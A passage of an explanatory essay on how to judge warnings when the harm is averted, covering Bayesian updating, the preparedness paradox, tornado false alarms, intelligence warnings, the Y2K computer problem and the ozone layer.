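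However, even if nobody reads this forecast, people may still respond to warnings from others. If there is a 20% chance of that, the system would forecast 50%, and a reader who took this as the risk of doing nothing would underestimate that risk by ten percentage points. On its own, the method also gives no estimate of the risk if people do respond, which a council needs too.

Hiding forecasts also has drawbacks. In the example, people face a 60% risk instead of 30% each time a forecast is hidden. Hiding 1% of forecasts would add only 0.3 percentage points to the average risk, but officials would still have to explain to a flooded town that they held back its warning to keep the forecaster honest. Only about ten of every 1,000 forecasts could be scored, and a forecast about the next 20 years would have to stay hidden for 20 years before anyone could score it.

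## How to judge a warning when the harm does not happen

Suppose the council reads the engineer's forecast and pays for thorough drainage work, and the dam survives the winter. The engineer says the work saved the town. A councillor who voted against it says the dam was never going to burst and the town wasted its money.

The councillor is right to be suspicious, because a warner can say "We prevented it" whether or not the danger was real. The same problem applies to a critic who says "Nothing happened, so it was a false alarm."

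### How much a quiet winter shows

Suppose the danger to the dam is either serious or exaggerated, and before the winter we consider the two equally likely. If it is serious, the risk of harm is 60% without a response and 10% with one. If it is exaggerated, the risk is 5% either way.

Suppose people respond to 200 warnings, 100 serious and 100 exaggerated. No harm occurs in 90 of the serious cases and 95 of the exaggerated ones. Of these 185 cases without harm, 90, or about 49%, were serious. So if you initially thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was serious, a winter without harm should lower your estimate by only about one percentage point.

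If nobody responds to the warning, no harm occurs in only 40 of the cases where the danger was serious, but still in 95 of those where it was exaggerated. Your belief that the danger was serious should then fall to 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

| What happened | Serious cases (out of 100) | Exaggerated cases (out of 100) | Chance that the danger was serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response, no harm | 90 | 95 | 49% |
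| No response, no harm | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Response, harm | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| No response, harm | 60 | 5 | 92% |

This way of updating a belief comes from Bayes' theorem. The strength of the evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of what we saw if the danger was serious, divided by its probability if the danger was exaggerated. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way. A quiet winter after a response has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, and a quiet winter without one has a ratio of about 0.42. If each winter were a separate trial of the same danger, 16 quiet winters with a response would lower our belief about as much as one quiet winter without a response.

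The engineer should also be more modest about what the drainage achieved. In the 100 serious cases, the response cut the number of harms from 60 to 10. If it never caused harm, it prevented harm in 50 cases, which is 27% of the 185 quiet cases. So the drainage probably did not save the town, although it may still have been well worth buying.

These figures depend on how well the response works. If drainage cut the serious risk to 5%, a quiet winter would not be evidence either way. If drainage removed the risk completely, a quiet winter would slightly raise our belief in the serious danger, to 51%. An engineer who wants to look right therefore has a reason to decide afterwards that the drainage was extremely effective, so what she said about it beforehand is worth checking. The figures also assume that the council was equally likely to respond to either kind of danger. If councils respond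 more often to serious dangers, this council's response is itself some evidence that the dam was in trouble.

The *preparedness paradox* is the tendency to judge a danger unreal because preparation kept the damage small. In this example, someone who sees the quiet winter but forgets the drainage will lower their belief to 30%, when they should have lowered it only to 49%. They may then vote against repairs next time, when the danger could be just as great.

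*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* describes a related mistake by people who don't prepare. One civilisation finds and deflects asteroids, and another spends nothing on defence. As long as no asteroid hits, both think their policy is working. If an asteroid destroys the second civilisation, nobody is left there to admit the mistake, so the only unprepared people who can look back on their record are the lucky ones. The second civilisation's only evidence is that it has survived, whereas the first has better evidence because it has records of the asteroids it deflected and can calculate where each would have gone.

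### Forecasts that change the evidence about themselves

The drainage weakened the evidence from a quiet winter, but publishing a forecast can also strengthen the evidence or reverse it. Kopec shows this with an election in which three people, A, B and C, vote for X or Y. An analyst hypothesises that A will vote for X and therefore predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, each voter decides by tossing a coin. X then has a 3/4 chance of winning if A votes for X and a 1/4 chance if A votes for Y, so a win for X supports the hypothesis with a likelihood ratio of 3.

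Kopec then considers three ways in which the voters might react to hearing the prediction over a loudspeaker:

| Reaction | Chance that X wins if A votes for X | Chance that X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because nobody hears the prediction | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X whatever A does | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| B and C both vote for X if A votes for Y | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
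| B and C both vote for X if A votes for X | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

In the third row, X's victory is evidence *against* the hypothesis that led the analyst to predict it. An analyst who started at even odds and didn't know about the reaction would become 75% confident in the hypothesis, when the correct figure is 43%. If publication guarantees that X wins, the ratio is 1 and the result isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis.

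Kopec says the same problems arise in reverse for self-defeating predictions. To learn anything from the outcome of a warning, we therefore need to know how people would have reacted both if the danger was real and if it was not.

Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to catch because they look like successes. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, imagine a city whose police use software to predict where crime will be high. An unnoticed bug makes the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places. They record more crime because more officers are there to see it, and the captain concludes that the software works. A second captain changes which officers patrol those places but not how many. After a month, the crime figures don't match the predictions, so this captain has a reason to look for a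 fault. A third captain sends officers away from the predicted places. The police then record less crime there, and this captain also notices that something is wrong.

King and Mertens conclude that self-fulfilling predictions, unlike self-defeating ones, are unusual in giving no "error signal". That is true of the third captain, but it helps less with warnings. When a forecast harm doesn't occur, everyone can see the mismatch, but either a faulty forecast or a successful response would produce it. A warner who hoped the harm wouldn't happen also has little reason to look for a fault in the forecast.

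The first captain's problem also arises in medicine. In *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, Mayli M. describes Chris, a coma patient whose brain tests predict death or a lasting disorder of consciousness. Doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and he dies. The prediction has come true, and it will be recorded as correct even if he would have recovered with treatment. The same will happen with other patients like him.

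If we judge warners only by whether the harm occurred, we will credit someone whose baseless warning starts a bank run and fault someone whose sound warning prevents one.

### Telling prevention from exaggeration

King and Mertens suggest comparing the results with a control group for which nobody uses the predictions. Nobody is likely to leave a dangerous dam undrained as a control, but a neighbouring town may have ignored the same warning. Suppose that town has a similar dam, and we are sure that either both dams were in serious danger or neither was. If the neighbour's undrained dam bursts, our estimate of the probability that both were in serious danger should rise from 49% to 92%. If it survives, our estimate should fall to about 29%.

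This comparison can mislead if the neighbour did nothing because its dam was sounder, or if the neighbour benefited from other people's work. A country that spent little on the Year 2000 computer problem, for instance, may have been using software that others had repaired. Some dangers, such as damage to the ozone layer, affect the whole world, so there is no untreated case to compare.

When nobody ignored the warning completely, partial and late responses can help show whether it was right. If drainage works, among dams in similar condition, those drained in October should do better than those drained in January, and those with half the pipes should fall in between. This pattern is harder to explain if the danger was never real. However, towns that act early may also be richer or better run, which would protect them anyway. People also tend to act when things look worst, so a town that starts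 pumping when the river is at its highest will see the water fall afterwards even if the pumps are useless.

Warnings also usually imply that certain things will happen before the harm does. The engineer might predict that water will start seeping through the base of the dam by November, before anyone can install the drainage. Suppose there is an 80% chance of this if the danger is serious and a 20% chance if it is exaggerated. If the water appears, the likelihood ratio is 4, and our belief that the danger is serious rises from 50% to 80%. The quiet winter that follows lowers it only to 79%, so the early sign is much stronger evidence than the final outcome.

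Intermediate predictions are less useful if they would also come true under the rival explanation. Many old dams seep for decades without bursting, and finding seepage proves little if it is nearly as common in those dams as in dams that burst. Someone who makes many such predictions can also point afterwards to the few that came true. Inspectors who have just read a warning will look harder and find more cracks, even if the dam has not got worse.

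Sometimes we can check the mechanism directly. Engineers can test how much pressure samples from the dam withstand, and programmers could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 to see whether it failed. This evidence is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on how people responded to the warning. But it usually concerns one part of a larger system. A weak sample doesn't prove that the whole dam will burst, and a computer failure may do little damage if the staff can manage with paper for a week. Tests of separate parts can also miss a disaster that occurs only when several parts fail together.

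Finally, researchers can use a model to estimate what would have happened without the response. For a danger that affects the whole world, there may be no other way to quantify the harm avoided. But this reasoning can be circular. If the engineer's model gave a 60% risk before the winter and she runs it again in spring with the drainage removed, it will give 60% again, and she will have learned nothing new. Her model is more convincing if it also gives correct results for dams whose data she didn't use to build it. A model may also exaggerate the benefit of a warning by assuming that people would otherwise have done nothing, when many would have acted as soon as they saw the water rising.

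None of these methods is decisive, but they go wrong for different reasons. A difference between the two towns could distort the comparison, but it would not affect a laboratory test of the concrete. If the comparison, the early signs and the laboratory tests all support the engineer, it is hard to argue that the danger was imaginary. The councillor can reasonably remain sceptical if the engineer's only evidence is the quiet winter.

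### Warnings of attack

Intelligence analysts who warn of an attack face an extra difficulty because the attacker can also respond to the warning. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, cites the historian Avi Shlaim on this point. If analysts predict a war and the other side calls it off because it has lost the advantage of surprise, the analysts have succeeded, but their prediction turns out to be false and people will trust them less.

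Unlike a failing dam, an attacker can also wait. An army that sees its opponents mobilise can stand down, then attack a few months later. A quiet month after a warning of attack therefore doesn't prove that the enemy has given up, let alone that it never had a plan. The best evidence may come years later, if historians find orders to attack that were issued and then cancelled, because these would show directly that the enemy had a plan and called it off.

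In May 1973, the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely than it later did in October. No attack came in May. According to a personal communication that Betts cites from Michael Handel, another scholar of military surprise, David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, lost credibility as a result. He could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers. In October he was right, but he couldn't persuade his colleagues before Egypt and Syria attacked. Elazar would have lost credibility in the same way even if the precautions in May had prevented an attack.

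Betts also repeats a story about a British official who served in the Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war. "I denied it each time," he reputedly said. "I was only wrong twice." His record sounds excellent, but the two wars he failed to predict were presumably the First and Second World Wars.

Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war that military planners who wait for unmistakable evidence of an attack can't rely on getting it. Anyone who acts on weaker evidence will have to accept some false alarms, so it matters whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning.

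### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Tornadoes are useful for studying this because taking shelter cannot prevent one. If the US National Weather Service issues a warning and no tornado appears in the area, the warning was a false alarm, because people's response could not have stopped the tornado. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Many forecasters fear a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard too many false alarms stop taking shelter.

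The strongest evidence for the effect comes from tornado deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. With other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in that share (a typical difference between areas) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The paper also found that false alarms led to about as many deaths as longer notice prevented. It estimated that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

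However, Simmons and Sutter had no data on whether people took shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues collected data on people's responses for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) by telephoning 804 people soon after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. They estimated that the odds of acting were about 18% lower where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher.

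Oddly, these people didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Perhaps false alarms change people's habits without their noticing, or perhaps the counties differed in some other way that affected behaviour. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

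A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such effect. On average, people guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the real figure for their counties was close to 90%. The real figure did not predict whether they said they had acted on a warning, and people who *believed* that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. In the same survey, 58% agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, while 38% agreed that false alarms made them more likely to second-guess later warnings.

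This is good evidence against a large and universal cry-wolf effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Lim and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of what they had done and would do, and people may describe themselves as more sensible than they are. The typical county had issued only about a dozen warnings in five years, so its share of false alarms depended partly on chance, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Simmons and Sutter used data on deaths, which avoids the problem with self-reports, but areas with more false alarms may have been more dangerous for reasons their analysis missed.

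Anecdotes tend to support the cry-wolf theory, that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a man named Spann, who had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2011, when almost 80% of warnings there were false. But that rate is barely above the national average, so it can't explain much about why Birmingham in particular suffered.

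False alarms may also get the blame when people had nowhere safe to go. In *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on a single day in 2017. The survivors had followed the threat and tried to respond to it, but many had no safe place to shelter. Eleven of the dead were in two manufactured home parks without storm shelters, and fewer false alarms would not have changed that. We can't generalize from 23 survivors to everyone who hears a warning, or to those who died.

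A siren that goes off by mistake may do more damage than a forecast that was reasonable but wrong. In Carnation, Washington, an emergency siren repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded now, she would wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real, though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision. When Trainor and colleagues asked interviewees what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public, which can reduce scepticism and build trust in later warnings. After a false tornado warning, an agency could show people the rotating cloud that appeared on the radar but never reached the ground.

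## The Year 2000 computer problem

The Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is much like the case of the engineer's dam. People spent a great deal of money on repairs, very little went wrong, and they have argued ever since about whether the repairs were the reason. We can answer that question more fully for Y2K than for the dam, because the warnings covered several kinds of equipment, and the evidence is much better for some kinds than for others.

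### How the fault worked

Computer memory used to be very expensive. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), put the price in the early 1960s at about $1 per byte, enough to hold one digit. Programmers therefore left out the century and stored 1968 as 68. They knew this would cause trouble in 2000, but didn't expect anyone to still be using their programs by then.

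The committee gives the example of calculating the time from July 1, 1998 to July 1, 2005, which is seven years. A program that stores only the last two digits of each year subtracts 98 from 5 and gets −93, or 93 if it ignores the minus sign. The committee adds that some programs would get −7. If a bank charged simple interest of 5% a year on a $1,000 loan, the interest for those seven years should be $350, but a program that used 93 years would calculate $4,650.

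Programmers could repair such a program by storing all four digits of the year. If there was too little memory for that, they could make the program treat, for example, 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999, as an article in The Conversation explains.

One worry was business software, such as payroll, billing and tax programs, which uses dates constantly. The other was *embedded chips*, the small processors inside lifts, pipelines, medical devices and power stations. Most of them had no date problem, but nobody had a list of the ones that did, and engineers often had to replace a faulty chip because they couldn't easily reprogram it.

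### What officials forecast

*The Year 2000* (1998), a draft report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, contains both conditional and overall forecasts. Its warning that "without conversion" many systems would read 00 as 1900 describes what would happen if nobody responded. Its conclusion that significant short-term economic harm was likely has no such condition. Most of the studies the OECD reviewed predicted a loss of between 0.3% and 1.1% of national output over two years. Edward Yardeni, chief economist of Deutsche Bank Securities, put the chance of a severe global recession at 70%, but he assumed that preparations were going worse than other forecasters thought. Anyone who shared his reasoning should have lowered that figure as the repairs progressed.

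The Senate committee was more cautious in February 1999. Its leaders wrote that it "cannot predict what will occur on January 1, 2000" because the data did not exist. The committee thought a long nationwide blackout unlikely and promised that "planes will not fall out of the sky". It had no data to suggest that American society or the economy would collapse, and it suggested that people prepare roughly as they would for a winter storm. It did predict, without conditions, that there would be some disruptions, perhaps significant ones, and that other countries might fare worse.

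Official forecasts were milder still by the end of 1999. In November 1999, the U.S. Department of Commerce noted in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* that recent studies generally predicted smaller losses than the worst forecasts. President Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. Overall forecasts should become milder when people respond to a warning.

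Most of the public seems to have understood that serious disruption was unlikely. In an Ipsos (1999) poll of 21 countries and territories that December, only 8% of those with an opinion expected serious and widespread disruption, and 51% expected little or no economic damage. In the United States, the figures were 2% and 63%.

Other people did predict collapse. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) mentions Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, and others who expected "The End of The World As We Know It". It also quotes John Koskinen, who ran the US government's Y2K programme, as saying in January 2000 that experts had convinced him two years earlier that the world as we knew it would end *if nobody did anything more*. That is a baseline forecast, so Koskinen could consistently hold it while telling Americans that the lights would stay on. North's followers, who stored food because they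 expected the repairs to fail, were making an overall forecast.

People who worked on the repairs could not be certain of the outcome either. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, describes a conference in late January 2000 at which an annoyed audience member asked Joe Weiss, of the Electric Power Research Institute, why he hadn't told people that the power grid would work. Weiss replied, "We did not know that it would work ..."

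### The repairs and their cost

Between about 1995 and 1999, companies and governments searched their systems for dates, repaired or replaced what they found, tested the results and planned for failures. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), gives an estimate of $100 billion of spending in the United States, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. The consultancy Gartner estimated the American total at $150 billion to $225 billion. The research company IDC estimated worldwide spending at $320 billion, and a *Newsweek* journalist estimated it at $500 billion.

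These figures are rough because organisations had no common way of counting, and many multiplied their lines of code by a price per line, often $1. Some of the money also went on new equipment they would have bought a few years later anyway.

The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the Ministry of Defence identified over 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical to its work. The Ministry found that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work, and spent around £150 million. The tax authority spent £30 million and thought that a failure of its main systems could have cost up to ten times as much. The tax authority had an obvious interest in making its spending look sensible, but the Ministry's figures at least record faults it had found.

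### What went wrong in January 2000

The Senate committee counted hundreds of computer problems but found no serious disruption. A US spy satellite system failed for a time. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, made $50 million in payments one day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down, and an English register office put the year 1900 on birth certificates. One of the worst problems on the committee's list was a failed boiler pump that left 8,900 people in the far east of Russia without heat.

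Some of the trouble came from the repairs. A phone company in Milwaukee had to reprint part of its directory because its new, Y2K-ready software had filled the government listings with errors. Lamonts, a chain of 38 department stores, went bankrupt and partly blamed the cost of its Y2K work.

The committee warned that it had not verified every incident or confirmed that a date fault was the cause. It also thought that most failures would never become public, because companies and governments had no reason to report problems they could fix quietly. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. According to Umpleby, only 4% of the reported failures caused a significant interruption.

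Precautions on the night also helped. Many organisations had extra staff standing by or ran equipment by hand, and others switched it off. Umpleby cites one report that electricity use fell to a third of its normal level, so when some generating equipment failed, other plants could easily replace the lost power.

The good results abroad surprised the committee, though those in the United States did not. Bankers were surprised too. "We expected there to be some significant blowouts," said Maggie Parent, who represented Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international banking group on Y2K. Her comment appeared in a press report that the Cult Education Institute reposted as *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

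The largest error in the forecasts was about embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. The OECD had reported that there might be as many as 25 billion chips in the world. With that many chips, the earlier rate would mean at least 500 million failures, and the later one about 250,000. The tests were done before the date change, so the repairs cannot explain the lower figure.

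### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

Quiggin had been sceptical in print since September 1999, so his criticism was not just hindsight. He accepts that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems and had useful side effects, but argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He would have repaired in advance only the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, and fixed the others only when they broke, a policy known as "fix on failure".

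His best-known evidence comes from Italy. The country's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and months before the deadline its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. English-speaking governments and advisers were alarmed, and one British body told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks. Italy then entered 2000 about as smoothly as Australia, which had spent an estimated A$12 billion.

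Small firms provide a similar comparison. In early 1999 the Senate committee cited a survey in which more than 40% of America's 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing. Few of them reported trouble when they reopened in January.

Quiggin also thinks people should have noticed the lack of serious failures in 1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and Gartner had predicted that 35% of all Y2K failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of the number that would fail in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

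Finally, Quiggin explains why so many sensible people might have overspent. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money but a great deal of blame, and possibly a lawsuit, if something broke. Recommending that everything be repaired was safe, because people could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. He thinks lawsuits help explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, where people rely more on the courts to settle blame.

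Other critics thought the waste was smaller. IDC estimated in January 2000 that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion, as reported in Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*. That is less than a quarter of IDC's estimate of total spending. IDC based the figure partly on countries that had prepared less, such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug 'hype tax', claim researchers*. But it is hard to infer from Vietnam's experience what would have happened in Sweden if it had prepared less.

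### Why the late starters did so well

Defenders of the repairs give several explanations for the good luck of Italy and other late starters.

One explanation for why those who didn't prepare had few failures is that they used software other people had already repaired. The Conversation's article argues that those who prepared protected those who didn't, because software companies sent their corrections all over the world. The Senate's list of failures includes a few firms that had not installed such corrections. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged customers twice, and a small trucking firm in Portland that had not upgraded its BizWorks software lost access to all its accounts. These firms are close to the untreated comparison group that we usually lack after a successful response. Their failures suggest that the upgrades did prevent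 failures elsewhere, and that a small firm could often wait safely if someone else had already written the upgrade.

Quiggin replies that the official story was about checking vast numbers of individual devices, and that an American software patch could not have checked the devices in Italy. This is a good objection to the warnings about embedded chips, but a much weaker one to the warnings about business software, where one correction can repair thousands of copies.

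Late repairs were also much quicker and cheaper than early ones. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts, reported that repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and that automatic tools later cut this to a few cents. At those prices, repairing a program with 300,000 lines would have cost at least $300,000 in 1996 but perhaps $9,000 with the later tools. The Senate committee thought that forecasters had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999.

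Quiggin asks why, in that case, Australia did not wait as well. In hindsight, waiting might have saved money. But in 1996 experts expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 a line by 1998, so waiting seemed likely to cost more. And if every country had waited, none could have borrowed tools or experience from countries that had started earlier.

Some organisations avoided the date by turning back their clocks. A computer set to 1972 in 2000 has the right weekdays and the right leap year, and it won't reach the digits 00 for another 28 years. The Senate committee said that most of the fixes outside the United States were temporary ones of this kind. A country could therefore appear to be doing nothing and still have dealt with the immediate problem. These fixes also support Quiggin's argument, because they show that a cheap solution was sometimes enough, at least for equipment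 that did not have to exchange correct dates with anything else.

Multinational companies did a lot of work that governments didn't know about. Umpleby reports that when Italy's new Y2K coordinator started calling the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." The companies had apparently been working with utilities and important businesses for some time without telling the government. American embassies had heard much the same from companies in several countries in autumn 1999, which suggests the explanation wasn't invented in January. By November 1999 the US government was confident enough not to evacuate its citizens or send large stocks of emergency supplies abroad. Nobody seems to have recorded how many faults the companies found in Italy.

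The explanation that late starters had fewer computers works for very poor countries but not for Italy. Quiggin adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, since old programs were the most likely to use two-digit years. The Cooperation Center tried to adjust each country's spending for its number of automated systems, but the resulting index still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Falling prices and hidden spending may explain part of the gap, but differences in the number of computers can't, because the index already adjusts for them. In some countries, people could also do the computers' work by hand. When automatic systems at power stations in Russia and Ukraine had faults, staff ran the stations manually.

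Tests and inspections found faults before 2000, which is the most direct reply to Quiggin. About seven years before the deadline, an American missile warning system malfunctioned when testers set its clocks forward to January 1, 2000, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*. By early 1999, inspectors had found faults that needed fixing in medical devices, runway lighting, and the control systems for water and electricity. In the last days of 1999, emergency telephone systems in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during Y2K tests. These findings prove that the fault was real, but they don't show how much harm each failure would have done.

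Quiggin's argument from the lack of critical failures in 1999 is stronger than most of these replies allow. That lack was good evidence against many failures in 2000, but not against a few. Suppose that each critical failure had a 35% chance of appearing in 1999, independently of the others. With 20 such failures, the chance of seeing none that year would be less than one in 5,000. With only three, it would be about 27%.

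Experience before the date change was better evidence about business programs than about embedded chips. Business programs often process future dates, so their faults should have started to appear early, and more than 70% of companies in surveys taken before the date change had already had Y2K glitches. Gartner expected embedded chips to fail in a burst at the date change itself, so a lack of failures in 1999 was little evidence that they would keep working.

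The incentives explain how managers could have overspent, but they are not proof that managers did. For years, incentives had instead discouraged spending on repairs. The Senate committee complained in 1999 that most organisations had started too late, because repairs were hard to justify to shareholders and few people wanted to be associated with a project that might fail.

### Which warnings were right

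Good evidence supports the warnings about business software. Testers found the fault in many systems before 2000, most large companies had already run into it, and some firms that skipped the upgrades had failures. If nobody had repaired anything, a great many payrolls, bills and tax records would have been wrong at about the same time.

Some programs may not have been worth repairing in advance. In 1999 the Senate committee expected a company to need 3 to 15 days and $20,000 to $3.5 million to recover from the failure of an essential system. That might be manageable for a shop, but not for a tax authority. Quiggin's policy of repairing critical systems in advance and fixing the rest only if they failed would therefore probably have saved many small firms money. The policy is less convincing for large organisations, whose systems pass data to one another. A wrong date can spread through several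 systems before anyone notices, and may then be expensive to correct.

The forecasts about embedded chips were badly wrong. The Cooperation Center found that even chips with the fault often printed the wrong date or gave managers faulty information without interrupting the service. Officials might have learned sooner that the forecasts were wrong by testing a random sample. At a failure rate of 2%, a sample of 1,000 chips would contain about 20 bad ones, whereas at 0.001% it would almost certainly contain none. Such a sample would have been hard to draw because nobody knew where all the chips were, and even a tiny failure rate would have been alarming if the bad chips were in nuclear plants. But only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that worried people most, which are used in power grids, pipelines and chemical works. Testing their products first would have been a cheap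 way to find out how serious the problem was.

There is no good evidence that society would have collapsed. That would have required many essential services to fail together, with staff unable to repair them or work around the failures. The low failure rate for chips makes this hard to believe, even if people had done much less to prepare. But according to Newsday, Koskinen told Congress in early 2000 that everyone he knew who had worked on Y2K believed they had avoided "a major risk of systemic failure". These people knew the systems well, but they had also just spent years on the repairs. Infrastructure staff coped well with the failures that occurred, but those failures were too few to show how staff would have coped with thousands at once.

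### Almost nobody checked

Umpleby called Y2K a large-scale social experiment, because the same threat reached every country at the same time. He hoped that social scientists would study it, but hardly any did. Australia's official report on its A$12 billion programme ran to 17 pages, and Quiggin found no attempt in it to compare costs with benefits. The National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007), a detailed study of the US Air Force's response, noted how little analysis anyone had done after January 1, 2000, and suggested that people had lost interest because so many now thought Y2K was a hoax. The preparedness paradox therefore hindered research too, since the belief that there had been no danger discouraged the studies that could have tested it.

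A 2006 study, one of the few later ones the Council mentions, found that companies that had invested heavily in computers before 2000 were better placed to do business online afterwards. That benefit is real, but it isn't evidence of how many failures the repairs prevented.

More recent anniversaries have produced interviews and commentary rather than new measurements. In KSJD's *Y2K* (2024), the historian Zachary Loeb observed that people remember the early, exaggerated warnings and then not much happening. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin still found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how dangerous the problem had been or whether another response would have been better. Quiggin wrote that "no one much has changed their mind". Those who did the repairs still considered them a great success, and the sceptics still pointed to the missing evaluation.

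## The ozone layer

Scientists were measuring ozone before anyone worried about it and have continued ever since. Their records are strong evidence that a warning prevented serious harm, even though several of the early forecasts were wrong. The evidence for Y2K is much weaker, because hardly anyone studied what the repairs had prevented.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet (UV) light that would otherwise cause more sunburn and skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers began using in the 1930s in refrigerators and sprays. NASA's *The World We Avoided by Protecting the Ozone Layer* explains that they don't react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere.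 There, UV light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

1. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
2. The new molecule, chlorine monoxide, meets a loose oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine is free again (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

Because the reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another compound traps it. Bromine, from a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, destroys ozone even more efficiently.

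### The forecasts of 1974 to 1984

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that CFCs destroy ozone in *Nature* in 1974. They estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and that concentrations could reach 10 to 30 times the level at the time. These were baseline forecasts, because they assumed that people would keep releasing CFCs. Both men then campaigned for restrictions. Rowland later asked what use it was to have a science good enough to make predictions if all we do is "stand around and wait for them to come true".

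The US National Academy of Sciences went on to estimate how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions continued at about their current rate. Its answer kept changing:

| Year of the estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Another assessment in 1979 projected an ozone loss of 15–18% if CFCs added 5.5 to 7 parts per billion of chlorine to the stratosphere, according to *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009).

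Most of the changes in the forecasts came from new laboratory work. In 1976, for example, chemists realised that a lot of chlorine would end up in chlorine nitrate, a compound that does not destroy ozone, so the forecasts of ozone loss fell. They rose again a year later, when chemists found that a different reaction was faster than they had thought. By 1984 a sensible reader of these reports could have concluded that the danger was real but small.

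### The hole that the models missed

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units to about 200, below the 220 that scientists use to define an ozone "hole". A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. NASA satellite data confirmed the loss and showed how far it extended.

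The models had predicted a loss of a few per cent over many decades, and they were wrong because they left out clouds. In the Antarctic winter the stratosphere gets so cold that clouds form even in its very dry air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine from harmless compounds, including chlorine nitrate, into forms that destroy ozone as soon as the sun returns in September. The destruction stops when the air warms in late spring.

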